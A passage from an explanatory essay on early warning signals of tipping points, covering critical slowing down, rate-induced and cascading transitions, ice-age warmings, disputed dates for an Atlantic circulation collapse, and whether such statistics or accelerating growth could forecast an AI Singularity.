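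Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued that only a rise in both variance and autocorrelation signals an approaching bifurcation. In the standard formulas, the variance divided by the correlation time equals *s*²/2, so if the noise is constant, both measures must rise together as a state loses stability. For autocorrelation to rise alone, the noise would have to shrink in exact step with the recovery rate, which would be a remarkable coincidence. They used this argument against an earlier claim that a rise in autocorrelation alone had preceded abrupt climate changes.

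None of the warmings passed the test. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that the warmings were caused by noise and had "very limited predictability". The intervals between warmings supported this view, since they fit the pattern expected of random events with a constant risk.

But a missing signal is weaker evidence than Ditlevsen and Johnsen took it to be. Boers points out that in a system with many interacting parts, other variables can hide the signals of even a simple fold. The standard formulas assume that each random shock is independent of the last, but Kuehn, Lux and Neamtu (2022), in *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations*, proved that when each shock depends on earlier ones, the expected rise before a bifurcation can change its form or disappear. A short record can also conceal a rise in variance, so strictly requiring both signals will probably miss some real cases.

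*Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011) later argued that averaging over all the events might reveal signals too weak to see in any one of them. Boers notes that this approach found weak signals, but that a few strong events could have dominated the average. In his own study, he used a finer record, with a value every five years, and removed fluctuations slower than a century. He found that variance rose significantly before 12 of 17 warmings, autocorrelation before 7, and both before 6.

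To check whether chance could explain these counts, Boers picked 17 random dates from the record, counted the signals before them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The real warmings had significantly more signals than the random dates. He concluded that the warmings were not caused purely by noise. Still, he wrote that the signals carry "little predictive power", because false alarms would be common and nobody knows how soon a warming should follow a signal. By Ditlevsen and Johnsen's standard, 11 of the 17 warmings came without warning. A record of dust from the same core, which closely follows the temperature record, did not contain a significant number of signals.

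Boers later rechecked the result in several Greenland cores with Martin Rypdal, who had first proposed looking at the faster fluctuations, and Clara Hummel. They found the warning signals inconclusive (Hummel, Boers and Rypdal, 2025, *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*). *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) continues the debate, returning to the northern Greenland core with another statistical method.

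*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) is the most direct test so far. It uses large volcanic eruptions to study how the ice-age climate recovered from disturbances. Individual eruptions differ greatly, but the average over many of them is a fairly constant disturbance. Lohmann used 526 eruptions from the cold periods and 220 from the milder ones, divided each period into three equal parts, and compared the climate's average response in each part across eight measurements from the ice.

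The response to eruptions didn't change before the warmings. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the mild periods, three of the eight measurements showed a stronger response, which seemed to last about two years longer. So the climate apparently slowed down before it cooled but not before it warmed. The usual statistical signals agreed only loosely with this direct test. Variance rose before the warmings too, though Lohmann has little confidence that this was a true precursor. Before the coolings, dust levels recovered more slowly from eruptions, but their variance didn't rise.

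The missing slowdown doesn't prove that chance caused the warmings. Lohmann cites evidence that they can be predicted well in advance, which would be impossible if they were caused by noise alone. They might be part of a self-sustaining cycle, or a response to conditions that changed too fast. Some of the eruptions may also have set off warmings before the cold state had fully weakened.

This dispute has lasted more than fifteen years, even though researchers can study many repetitions of the same event in one of the best climate records. A Singularity would give them only one case. Lohmann's method would also be hard to copy, because there have not been hundreds of comparable recessions or epidemics from which to average a society's recovery.

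With enough repetitions, even transitions caused by large shocks can become partly predictable. *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) studied r/place, a Reddit event in which millions of people coloured pixels on a shared canvas. Groups built pictures, which rival groups attacked and replaced. The researchers trained a program on thousands of these pictures, using measures such as how quickly damaged pixels returned to their old colour and how many users were new. The program detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent, and it still worked on the following year's event.

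Recovery slowed before some of these transitions and sped up before others, so a general rule would have predicted them poorly. The program did better than the generic signals because it was trained on many earlier transitions to recognize an impending attack. This approach can't be used for a Singularity because there are no past ones to train a program on.

### Change that outruns the system

In a rate-induced transition, the system tips because conditions change too fast, even though it would be stable under any of those conditions if they stood still. A simple example is

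d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *rt*)² − *m*

where *m* is a positive constant and *r* is the speed at which conditions change. Stop the clock at any moment, and *rt* becomes a fixed number. There is then a stable equilibrium at *x* = −*rt* − √*m* and an unstable one at *x* = −*rt* + √*m*. The gap between them is always 2√*m*, and the recovery rate is always 2√*m*, so this frozen system never weakens. The only thing that changes is where the equilibria are, since both slide downward at speed *r*.

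To see whether the system can keep up, measure its position relative to the moving equilibria by setting *y* = *x* + *rt*. The equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − (*m* − *r*)

If *r* is less than *m*, the system settles at *y* = −√(*m* − *r*) and trails its equilibrium by √*m* − √(*m* − *r*). When *m* = 1, it trails by 0.29 at a speed of 0.5 and by 0.68 at a speed of 0.9. If *r* is greater than *m*, the system cannot keep up at any position, and *x* runs away.

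The equation for *y* is a mirror image of the fold equation, with *m* − *r* in place of *m*, so slowing down can return. If conditions accelerate gradually, the system recovers from shocks at the rate 2√(*m* − *r*), which falls to zero as the speed approaches its critical value. An observer would have to measure deviations from the system's moving path to see this. If the speed jumps from well below *m* to above it, no warning sign appears beforehand.

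There may still be time to act after the jump. With *m* = 1 and a speed that jumps from zero to 1.1, the system takes about eight time units, or sixteen times its normal recovery time of half a unit, to reach the unstable equilibrium. If conditions stopped changing at any point before then, it would return to its stable equilibrium. The warning sign during this period is the growing distance between the system's current state and the state it would settle into if conditions stopped changing. Measuring that distance requires a model of where the system would settle.

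The "compost bomb" in peat soils is a natural example of rate-induced tipping. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, describe a model in which the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, but releases a burst of carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate. They compare this to a ball in a moving bowl. The bowl keeps its shape, but if it moves fast enough, the ball rides up the side and escapes.

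Ritchie and Sieber tested whether the standard signals would work in such a case. They used the equation above with *m* = 1, except that conditions changed along a smooth ramp that sped up, reached its fastest point at time zero and then levelled off. The ramp was slightly too slow to tip the system without noise, but with noise added, about 36 per cent of simulated histories tipped. Autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when the ramp was at its fastest, and variance rose later still. Tipping was most likely about 1.5 time units after the fastest point, so both signals still rose before it.

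The warning lasted at most about three recovery times. Ritchie and Sieber calculated variance and autocorrelation at each instant across the whole range of possible histories, but an observer with only one history has to estimate them from a stretch of past data, and three recovery times is far too short for that. Even a detected rise wouldn't show that the system will tip, since nearly two thirds of the histories in this example never did. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) examines whether a system whose variance and autocorrelation are both rising will tip.

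When conditions change quickly, there is less warning even if a system loses its stability in the ordinary way. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a thermoacoustic system, in which heat and sound can reinforce each other until the pressure swings violently. Autocorrelation gave warning well before the transition, while variance changed only once the swings had begun to grow. Warning time decreased as the experimenters changed the conditions faster, following an inverse power law.

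### When one system tips another

A system can also tip because something that drives it has tipped first. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow system that drives a fast one, where each has two stable states and tips at a fold. They call this an accelerating cascade because each system in the chain changes faster than the one before it.

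Their forecasting method relies on the square of the recovery rate falling in a straight line as a system moves steadily toward a fold. They estimated the recovery rate from recent fluctuations, squared it, fitted a line and extended that line to see whether it would come close to zero within a chosen period. To score the method, they tested how well its forecasts distinguished 100 simulated runs that tipped in that period from 100 that did not.

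For a single system moving steadily toward its threshold, the method worked well shortly before tipping but quickly lost skill at longer range. In a cascade, where a slow system pushes a fast one, forecasts for the fast system were worse but still had some skill when the push was proportional to the slow system's state. They were no better than guessing when the slow system pushed hard only during its own jump.

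In that last case, the fast system does tip at an ordinary fold and weakens first, but all of the weakening happens during the slow system's jump. Before the jump there is no trend to extend, however good the data, so any warning can last only about as long as the jump. Ashwin and colleagues give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which would release the most fresh water into the Atlantic while it was collapsing and could tip the ocean's circulation then.

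Analysts would do better to watch the slow system, whose own tipping may be detectable, but they have to know that the two systems are connected. AI development might contain such a chain, since chip factories and power stations take years to build while software can change in weeks. An analyst who tracked only the software could find it stable until a sudden expansion in computing power reached it.

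Ashwin and colleagues also describe ways the method can fail without a cascade. If conditions approach a threshold and then turn back, the recovery rate falls just as it would before tipping, and the method produces a false alarm. A system may also have several folds in a row. Data from before one fold don't help predict the next, because the system will be in a different state by then. If a Singularity came in stages, predicting one stage would not make the next easier to predict.

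### Steady progress that looks like a leap

A surprise doesn't require any of these instabilities. In what Sandberg calls "linear takeover", machine intelligence rises steadily, but people barely notice until it nears their own level. He bases the model on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the range of human intelligence is narrow, so machines would pass through it quickly. Sandberg also quotes Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

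Steady progress could look sudden, as some invented numbers show. Suppose machines start at zero and gain a constant 2 points a year, the human level is 100, and machines' apparent ability is multiplied by e, or about 2.7, for every 10 points. After 25 years they seem 0.7 per cent as able as a person, and after 40 years 14 per cent. After 50 years they seem equal to people, and after 55 nearly three times as able.

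Critical slowing down doesn't apply to steady growth, but this would be the easiest of these changes to forecast because it follows a straight line on the right scale. Two accurate measurements determine the line and the date it reaches 100. Even people's impressions would be enough if they were precise, because apparent ability doubles every three and a half years from the start. The change is surprising only because 0.7 per cent and 1.4 per cent both seem negligible.

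A claim that progress is "really" linear is hard to test, because nobody has a measure of intelligence on which equal steps mean the same thing for a primitive program and for a genius. Sandberg also allows that the machines' power to affect the world, and not just people's impression of them, may follow the steep curve, in which case the leap would be real.

Long tasks show how this could happen. If a machine must get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the task 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost none and then a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated by measuring the error rate per step.

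### An invention, a deployment and a feedback loop

A Singularity that began with a single invention would look most like a noise-induced transition. Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment finally works. The economy and society outside the laboratory could be as stable the day before as a year earlier, so their statistics would give no warning. The invention would be more like one enormous shock than a run of small ones, but it would be no easier to predict.

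One objection to this comparison is that research accumulates. Earlier discoveries, better tools and more researchers all make the next breakthrough easier, whereas the Kramers formula assumes a hill of fixed height. In the two-valley landscape with noise of 0.25, halving the height of the hill without changing its curvature cuts the average wait from 13,000 time units to about 240. The ball's recovery rate does not change, so its fluctuations would look almost the same. An observer would have to study the hill itself, for example by asking researchers which problems remain and how many groups are working on them.

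Rapid deployment has more in common with a rate-induced transition. Courts, schools and labour markets adapt at a limited pace, so a society might absorb a technology over fifty years but would be overwhelmed if the same technology arrived in five. A growing backlog would then be a better warning sign than slower recovery. Examples include laws that regulate products nobody uses any more and training courses for jobs that disappear before the students graduate. If this is the right comparison, slowing deployment could prevent the transition.

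Rate-induced tipping is the right comparison only if society has a stable way to live with the technology at every stage, including the last. If no such arrangement exists once machines can do all human work, slower deployment would only postpone the shift. The process would then be closer to a fold, and the usual signals might have time to appear. Nobody knows which of these is true, and the fact that society has coped with earlier technologies doesn't show that it could cope with the final stage of this one.

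The usual warning signals are most likely to work when feedback builds up slowly. Suppose each advance in AI improves researchers' tools and so leads to *g* further advances on average. While *g* is below 1, one extra advance produces an average of 1/(1 − *g*) advances in total, counting itself. That total is 2 when *g* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *g* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. As *g* approaches 1, each burst of progress takes longer to die away, which is another form of critical slowing down.

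Observers could see this happen only if *g* rose slowly compared with the time a burst takes to fade. But a single new system or a sudden expansion in computing power could suddenly raise *g* from 0.5 to 1.2, as in the cascade where the forecasts failed. If *g* is already above 1, bursts no longer die away, and an observer can study only the growth itself.

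## Telling a signal from noise

Variance and autocorrelation should rise as a stable state weakens, but they can also rise by chance or because people changed how they measure something. Tests for critical slowing down apply to a Singularity if it is a shift between two stable regimes. Biased selection and false alarms are problems for every warning sign, including accelerating growth and progress in AI.

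### Four steps and many choices

The standard procedure is to remove the trend, choose a window, compute the indicator, and test whether it rises from window to window. A reasonable choice at any of these steps can create a signal or hide one.

Accelerating growth can look like critical slowing down if an analyst has not fully removed the trend. For example, if noise with a standard deviation of 1 and no memory is added to a trend that climbs by 4 across the window, an analyst who leaves the trend in will find a variance of about 2.3 instead of 1 and an autocorrelation of about 0.57 instead of zero. If the trend gets steeper from one window to the next, both measures rise together, the combination that Ditlevsen and Johnsen required as proof of an approaching bifurcation. Growth also makes fluctuations larger. If an economy doubles in size and its ups and downs stay the same in percentage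 terms, their variance quadruples unless the analyst takes logarithms.

Too strong a filter is also a mistake, because a system that recovers slowly makes slow swings, which the filter removes along with the trend. *Predicting tipping points* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated runs through a fold. Autocorrelation calculated across all the runs at each moment climbed toward 1 before the jump. Estimates from single runs rose far less, even with the exact trend subtracted, and less still when a straight line fitted inside each window was subtracted instead. Historians are closest to the last case, because they have a single run and don't know the exact trend.

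The window should be long enough to measure the system's fluctuations and short enough to show change between windows. A series of 200 values with a window of 100 has 101 window positions, but only the first and last share no data. Neighbouring windows have 99 values in common, so the indicator drifts smoothly, which is easy to mistake for a trend.

Analysts usually summarise the trend with Kendall's tau. They compare the values at every pair of times, then take the share of pairs in which the later value is higher and subtract the share in which it is lower. For the values 0.50, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If every value is higher than the one before, tau is 1, even if the total rise is tiny.

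The windows overlap, so the usual significance tables for tau don't apply. Analysts instead generate surrogates, which are artificial series that resemble the real one but contain no slowing down. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes the common methods. One keeps the strength of every cycle in the data and randomises its timing, while another cuts the record into blocks and resamples them. Analysts conventionally call the trend significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the surrogates have a tau as high as that of the real series.

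This test rules out only the explanations built into the surrogates. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) produced significant trends from noise by imitating ordinary changes in record-keeping. When they filled the gaps in a record that became denser over time, variance rose, because the sparse early part was mostly smooth interpolation. When they averaged over a growing number of separate records, autocorrelation rose. Both practices are common in economic history, where early figures often come from a few benchmark years and later ones from annual surveys.

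Having many ways to run the analysis makes a false alarm more likely. Four ways of removing the trend, five window lengths and two indicators make 40 possible tests. If the tests were independent, an analyst who ran them all on pure noise would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Testing many places also makes false alarms more likely. In a climate simulation analysed by Rietkerk and colleagues, variance rose significantly across 24 per cent of the Earth's surface during a period that included a huge volcanic eruption. Neighbouring places have similar weather, and once the test allowed for this, the result was no longer significant.

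### How much history a test needs

The standard error of an autocorrelation *r* estimated from *n* values is about √((1 − *r*²)/*n*). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2022) use this formula for ocean data in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. With 50 values, the standard error is 0.11 when *r* is 0.6 and 0.08 when *r* is 0.8, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.14. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 between two separate windows is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, too little to rule out chance.

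The table shows the same rise for longer windows. The last column gives the chance that a real rise of this size passes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| Values in each window | Annual data needed for two windows | Size of the rise, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 years | 1.4 | 29% |
| 100 | 200 years | 2.0 | 52% |
| 200 | 400 years | 2.8 | 81% |
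| 500 | 1,000 years | 4.5 | 99% |

Few annual social statistics go back 400 years, let alone a thousand. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay roughly constant within each window, but no modern society has gone two centuries without large changes.

More frequent measurements may add little to a short record. If a system recovers at a rate of 0.2 a year and the record covers fifty years, annual data give the recovery rate with a standard error of about 50 per cent of its value. Monthly data provide twelve times as many observations but reduce the error only to about 45 per cent, because each month is so much like the next. The precision depends mainly on how many recovery times the record covers. Daily data can therefore be useful for a market that recovers within days, but they can't make up for a short history of a society that takes years to recover.

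### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that rested on the tiny probability that a random person would match a description of the culprit. The mistake was to treat this as the probability that the defendant was innocent, because in a city of millions, several innocent people might also match.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they test warning signals on historical records. They choose records that contain an abrupt shift and then look for signals before it. But some of those shifts happened by chance in systems that were not weakening, and choosing records for their outcome makes misleading patterns more common.

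To measure the effect, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was approaching a bifurcation, but in 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. They computed Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation using 500 observations from before each collapse. The values tended to be higher than in the full set of simulations, and many of the chance collapses seemed to have given warning.

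This happens because a population that drifts downward usually turns back before it reaches the threshold. The few that do reach it tend to get there in a quick run of downward steps. During such a run, each value is close to the one before it, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance. If the run fills much of the last window, the analyst sees a rising trend in both measures.

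The ecologist John Drake suggested that if such runs come before chance collapses, they could perhaps be used to forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a simulation of a system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip. The same rise in variance and autocorrelation appeared before any unusually large deviation. I think this rules out Drake's proposal as a general method, because the pattern shows that a large fluctuation is in progress but is little evidence of whether the system has another stable state to tip into.

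Replicated experiments avoid the bias because the experimenter counts every population, not only those that collapsed. Fitting an explicit model also helped. When Boettiger and Hastings fitted the equations of an approaching fold to the 266 chance collapses, none showed a significant approach, though they warned that this method isn't immune to the bias either. Anyone who looks for precursors of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to forecast a Singularity would also have to examine long stretches of history that no revolution followed, and count how often the same precursors appeared there.

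### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 5 per cent of periods precede a transition, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 periods, 50 precede a transition, and the test catches 40 of them. It also raises 190 false alarms in the other 950. An alarm is therefore right in 40 cases out of 230, or about 17 per cent. If only 1 per cent of periods precede a transition, the figure falls to about 4 per cent.

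A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more transitions. Analysts plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of transitions caught at each rate of false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* finds that summary statistics such as variance can be unreliable even in the best case. It recommends estimating the curve for the data at hand before relying on a signal.

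Rietkerk and colleagues give an example in which a statistically significant signal should lower the estimated probability of a transition. They use a simple model of Atlantic circulation in which the strength of one feedback determines whether the circulation tips or changes smoothly. Slowing down occurs in both versions. They suppose an analyst observes a tau of 0.3, which is significant at the 5 per cent level against random noise. In the model, this value is about five times more likely without a tipping point than with one. If experts had put the probability of tipping at 33 per cent, the observation should lower it to about 9 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that a signal that is significant against random noise must also be more likely before a transition than under the other realistic explanations to count as a warning.

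An alarm that is right only 17 per cent of the time can still justify action. If the response would prevent the harm, acting is worthwhile whenever the loss avoided is more than about six times the cost of acting. Du Plessis and colleagues add that an action with benefits and no drawbacks needs no warning system, since people should take it anyway. They also insist that forecasts have a time limit, because a forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified date can never turn out wrong, so nobody can measure its accuracy.

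### Shocks that hide the signal

If shocks become more persistent over time, autocorrelation rises even though the system recovers as quickly as before. Wars or epidemics that lasted longer than earlier ones could have this effect on economic data.

Shocks can also hide a real loss of stability. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, consider two quantities, *X* and *Y*, that don't influence each other but receive some of the same shocks. Only *X* is approaching a fold. An analyst sees only the difference between them, as an economist might follow the gap between two prices that react to the same news. A shared shock moves both in the same direction, so part of it cancels out in the difference.

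In their worked example, *Y* recovers at a rate of 1. As the recovery rate of *X* falls from 2 to 0.6, the variance of the measured difference drops from 0.46 to 0.17, and its autocorrelation drops from 0.47 to 0.15. An analyst would conclude that the system was becoming more stable, although *X* has covered 91 per cent of the distance to the fold. The variance doesn't return to its starting level until *X* has covered nearly 99 per cent. Morr and colleagues prove that some measurements will mislead in this way whenever the two quantities share shocks, though how badly depends on the details. Requiring variance and autocorrelation to agree wouldn't prevent the mistake here, because both fall.

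### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

All these problems come up in the dispute over the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would cool the North Atlantic region and shift rainfall around the world. Continuous monitoring began only in 2004, so researchers rely on indirect "fingerprints", such as sea surface temperature, for earlier years.

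In 2021 Boers reported early warning signals in several fingerprints, using a measure of recovery that allows for persistent shocks. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in the published version of *Warning of a forthcoming collapse*, also estimated a date for the collapse. They took temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic since 1870 and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They then assumed the circulation was approaching a fold at a constant speed and calculated when it would get there.

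Their 2022 preprint put the collapse at 2051, with an interval from 2026 to 2071. The current version of the published paper gives a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109. The published model has one more adjustable constant, and its interval is 72 years wide instead of 45.

Even if the model is right, a warning is possible only for a short period. With the best-fitting values, a 50-year window can reveal the rise in variance from about 59 years before the threshold. Autocorrelation would need a window of about 75 years at that point. By about 20 years before the threshold, a chance shock will on average tip the system in less than 50 years. Each result also describes the middle of its window, so an analyst using a 50-year window gets it 25 years late, which cuts the notice from 59 years to 34.

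Boers was among those who objected to the date. He and three colleagues, led by Maya Ben-Yami, replied in 2024 in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times*. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of a single temperature record to represent the whole circulation, and the treatment of gaps in old measurements. When they varied the data and assumptions, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

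Extending an uncertain line naturally gives such a wide range. If conditions change steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line before a fold. Suppose it has dropped from 1.0 to 0.6 in a century. At that rate, it will reach zero in another 150 years. If the present value is really 0.5, it will take 100 years; if 0.7, 233 years; and if 0.9, 900 years. Small errors in the slope can therefore put the date much too late, and if there is no real decline, the line never reaches zero.

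Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen defend their assumption of a fold on the grounds that the fold equation fits the curves well in climate models where the circulation collapses slowly. But *Predicting tipping points* notes that the circulation could also collapse in stages, with convection stopping in one region before another. It adds that in studies of simulated collapses, variability falls in about as many regions and variables as it rises. The published interval includes none of this uncertainty because its calculation assumes the model is correct.

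The record may also be too short. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The Ditlevsens used a temperature record of 150 years. Shell records go back further, and *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports two periods of lost stability in them. The overturning circulation did not collapse after the earlier one.

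Some researchers have turned to signs that depend on the physics of the Atlantic circulation. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on which stretch of the run they analysed. They proposed instead monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, because this amount reaches a minimum before the collapse. They concluded that the real ocean is on course to tip. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) ran another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. A jump like that would be easy to recognise, but its reliability as a warning depends on the accuracy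 of the simulation.

In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the evidence on the Atlantic Ocean circulation. According to the workshop's report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the climate warms, and that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false positives. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened since 1850 and whether it will tip. For a Singularity, analysts would have neither the equations of fluid motion nor an agreed quantity to measure, so there is little reason to expect statistical signals to work better there.

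### Detectors that learn from examples

Machine learning can avoid the need to choose an indicator in advance. Thomas Bury and colleagues introduced this approach in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). They simulated many random systems approaching common types of bifurcation and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns that precede them. The network generally outperformed variance and autocorrelation, and also predicted which type of bifurcation was coming.

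Later networks have also learned to anticipate rate-induced and noise-induced transitions. Du Plessis and colleagues report that these detectors can catch more transitions with fewer false alarms than the standard indicators, but remain prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Some give a probability of 1 well before a system tips, which is hard to interpret when conditions could still change. For noise-induced transitions, the simulations of Boettiger and Hastings suggest a demanding test of whether a detector can distinguish a fluctuation that will end in a transition from an equally large one that will end in recovery.

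Standard indicators are also less reliable when conditions change fast. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping (2026)* tested them on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. In the rate-induced case, the indicators tended to classify runs that recovered as tipping.

Falmagne and colleagues point out that a program trained on simulations can learn only the warning patterns that the simulated equations produce, and a real society may behave differently. So they trained theirs on real data from the Reddit event r/place. Their 2022 data set contained 1.53 million moments in the histories of the pictures that groups fought over, with 172 measurements for each moment.

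Even so, for warnings 20 minutes ahead, the program discriminated well for 41 per cent of the transitions but did no better than chance for 27 per cent. At one hour, those figures were 27 and 38 per cent. An early version also treated calm itself as a warning, because the researchers' definition of a transition required a calm period beforehand. They had to change the data to prevent this.

Suppose 5 per cent of moments preceded a transition. A detector as good as the published program, which caught half of the transitions with a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent, would be right in about 42 per cent of its alarms. That is much better than 17 per cent, but reaching that performance took thousands of recorded transitions.

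### An event with no precedent

*Predicting tipping points* calls forecasting a climate collapse a "zero-shot" problem because researchers can't check their method on earlier cases of the same event. A Singularity presents the same difficulty. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* makes the related point that nobody can confirm a climate model's prediction of tipping until the tipping has happened.

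Lohmann also describes a catch-22 in using generic signals. They are attractive because they don't require a detailed model of the system. But slowing down can precede a major collapse, a minor reorganisation or a smooth change, and an analyst needs such a model to tell which is coming. An analyst with a good enough model could look for more specific signs and might not need the generic ones.

Analysts can still fix the variable, the method of removing the trend, the window and the deadline before they look at the data, so that they can't search through 40 tests for a favourable one. They can also simulate a weakening system with a record as short as the real one and count how often their test detects it. The detection rate shows how much weight to give a negative result. With two windows of 50 values, the test in the table misses a real rise 71 per cent of the time. If the probability of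 a transition was 5 per cent before the test, finding no signal should reduce it only to about 3.7 per cent.

False alarms are easier to study than successes, because history contains many periods that no Singularity followed. Researchers can apply a proposed warning sign to those periods and count how often it appears. They can't measure how often it would appear before a Singularity, so that rate has to come from a theory of how one would happen. The prior probability of a Singularity has to come from judgement, and reasonable people disagree widely about it. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of transitions and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of periods that no transition follows. After an alarm, someone who started at 1 per cent should move to about 4 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent.

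## Accelerating growth as a warning sign

A runaway has no stable state that weakens beforehand, so the obvious warning sign to watch is growth itself. Researchers have looked for signs of a coming runaway in records of population, economic output and share prices, some of which span thousands of years. Several have published predicted dates for it.

### The doubling-time rule

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion as the quantity grows. The equation is

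*x* = *K*/(*T* − *t*)

where *K* is a constant and *T* is the finite-time singularity, the date at which *x* reaches infinity and by which the equation must have failed.

For *x* to double, the time left, *T* − *t*, must halve. With 100 years left, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and the third 12.5. The time left is always twice the current doubling time. It also equals 1 divided by the growth rate, so something growing hyperbolically at 2 per cent a year has 50 years left, and at 4 per cent it has 25.

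An observer who knew that growth was hyperbolic could calculate the date of the singularity from the current growth rate alone. But a rate of 2 per cent a year, for example, is also consistent with exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. To tell the two apart, the observer has to see the growth rate rise, which happens slowly at first. A hyperbolic growth rate that starts at 2 per cent reaches only 2.5 per cent after ten years.

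### What a growth model predicts

A simple model of research shows what would change as a runaway approached. Its numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that technology *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^*p* *L*

where *L* is the amount of research labour, *c* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly existing technology helps researchers to improve it further. Research labour grows at a constant rate *n*.

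The growth rate of technology, *g*, is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, which equals *c* *A*^(*p*−1) *L*. Since *A* grows at the rate *g* and *L* at the rate *n*, the growth rate itself changes according to

d*g*/d*t* = *g*(*n* − (1 − *p*)*g*)

When *p* is below 1, *g* settles at *n*/(1 − *p*), where the two terms in the bracket cancel. The model then has a stable state, which is a rate of growth, as in Hanson's reading of history. Writing *g* as its settled value times (1 + *u*) reduces the equation to d*u*/d*t* = −*nu* for small *u*. After a small shock, relative deviations therefore fade at the rate *n*, whatever *p* is.

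In this model, stronger feedback doesn't slow recovery. If research labour grows at *n* = 1 per cent a year, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the settled growth rate from 2 to 10 per cent, but recovery still takes about 100 years. *p* can get arbitrarily close to the threshold at 1 without critical slowing down. Recovery slows only if *n* falls, which also lowers the settled growth rate, so slower recovery is a sign of stagnation. If AI systems joined the research workforce and *n* rose to 10 per cent, recovery would take ten years instead of a hundred.

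When *p* is above 1, growth never settles at a steady rate. The table compares two histories in which growth starts at 2 per cent and *n* is 1 per cent.

| Year | Growth rate if *p* = 0.9 | Growth rate if *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 35 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| 60 | 3.1% | 20.5% |
| 65 | 3.2% | 45% |

With *p* at 1.5, technology reaches infinity after about 69 years. Halfway through that period, growth is near 5 per cent, which is high but not absurd.

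Suppose annual growth fluctuates around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independently from year to year. The difference between two ten-year averages then has a standard error of 0.9 points. Average growth is 2.2 per cent in the first decade and 3.6 per cent in the third, a gap of only 1.5 standard errors. By the fourth decade the average is 4.9 per cent and the gap is three standard errors. The acceleration would therefore be plain by about year 40, with almost 30 years left. That is much better warning than most of the statistical signals in earlier sections could offer.

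The harder problem is that growth also rises when *p* is 0.9, but then levels off at a steady 10 per cent. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test to distinguish this case from a runaway. Over a moving window, the analyst estimates the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. A value above 1 is the condition for a runaway, provided that no physical limit, such as memory or electric power, is about to constrain growth.

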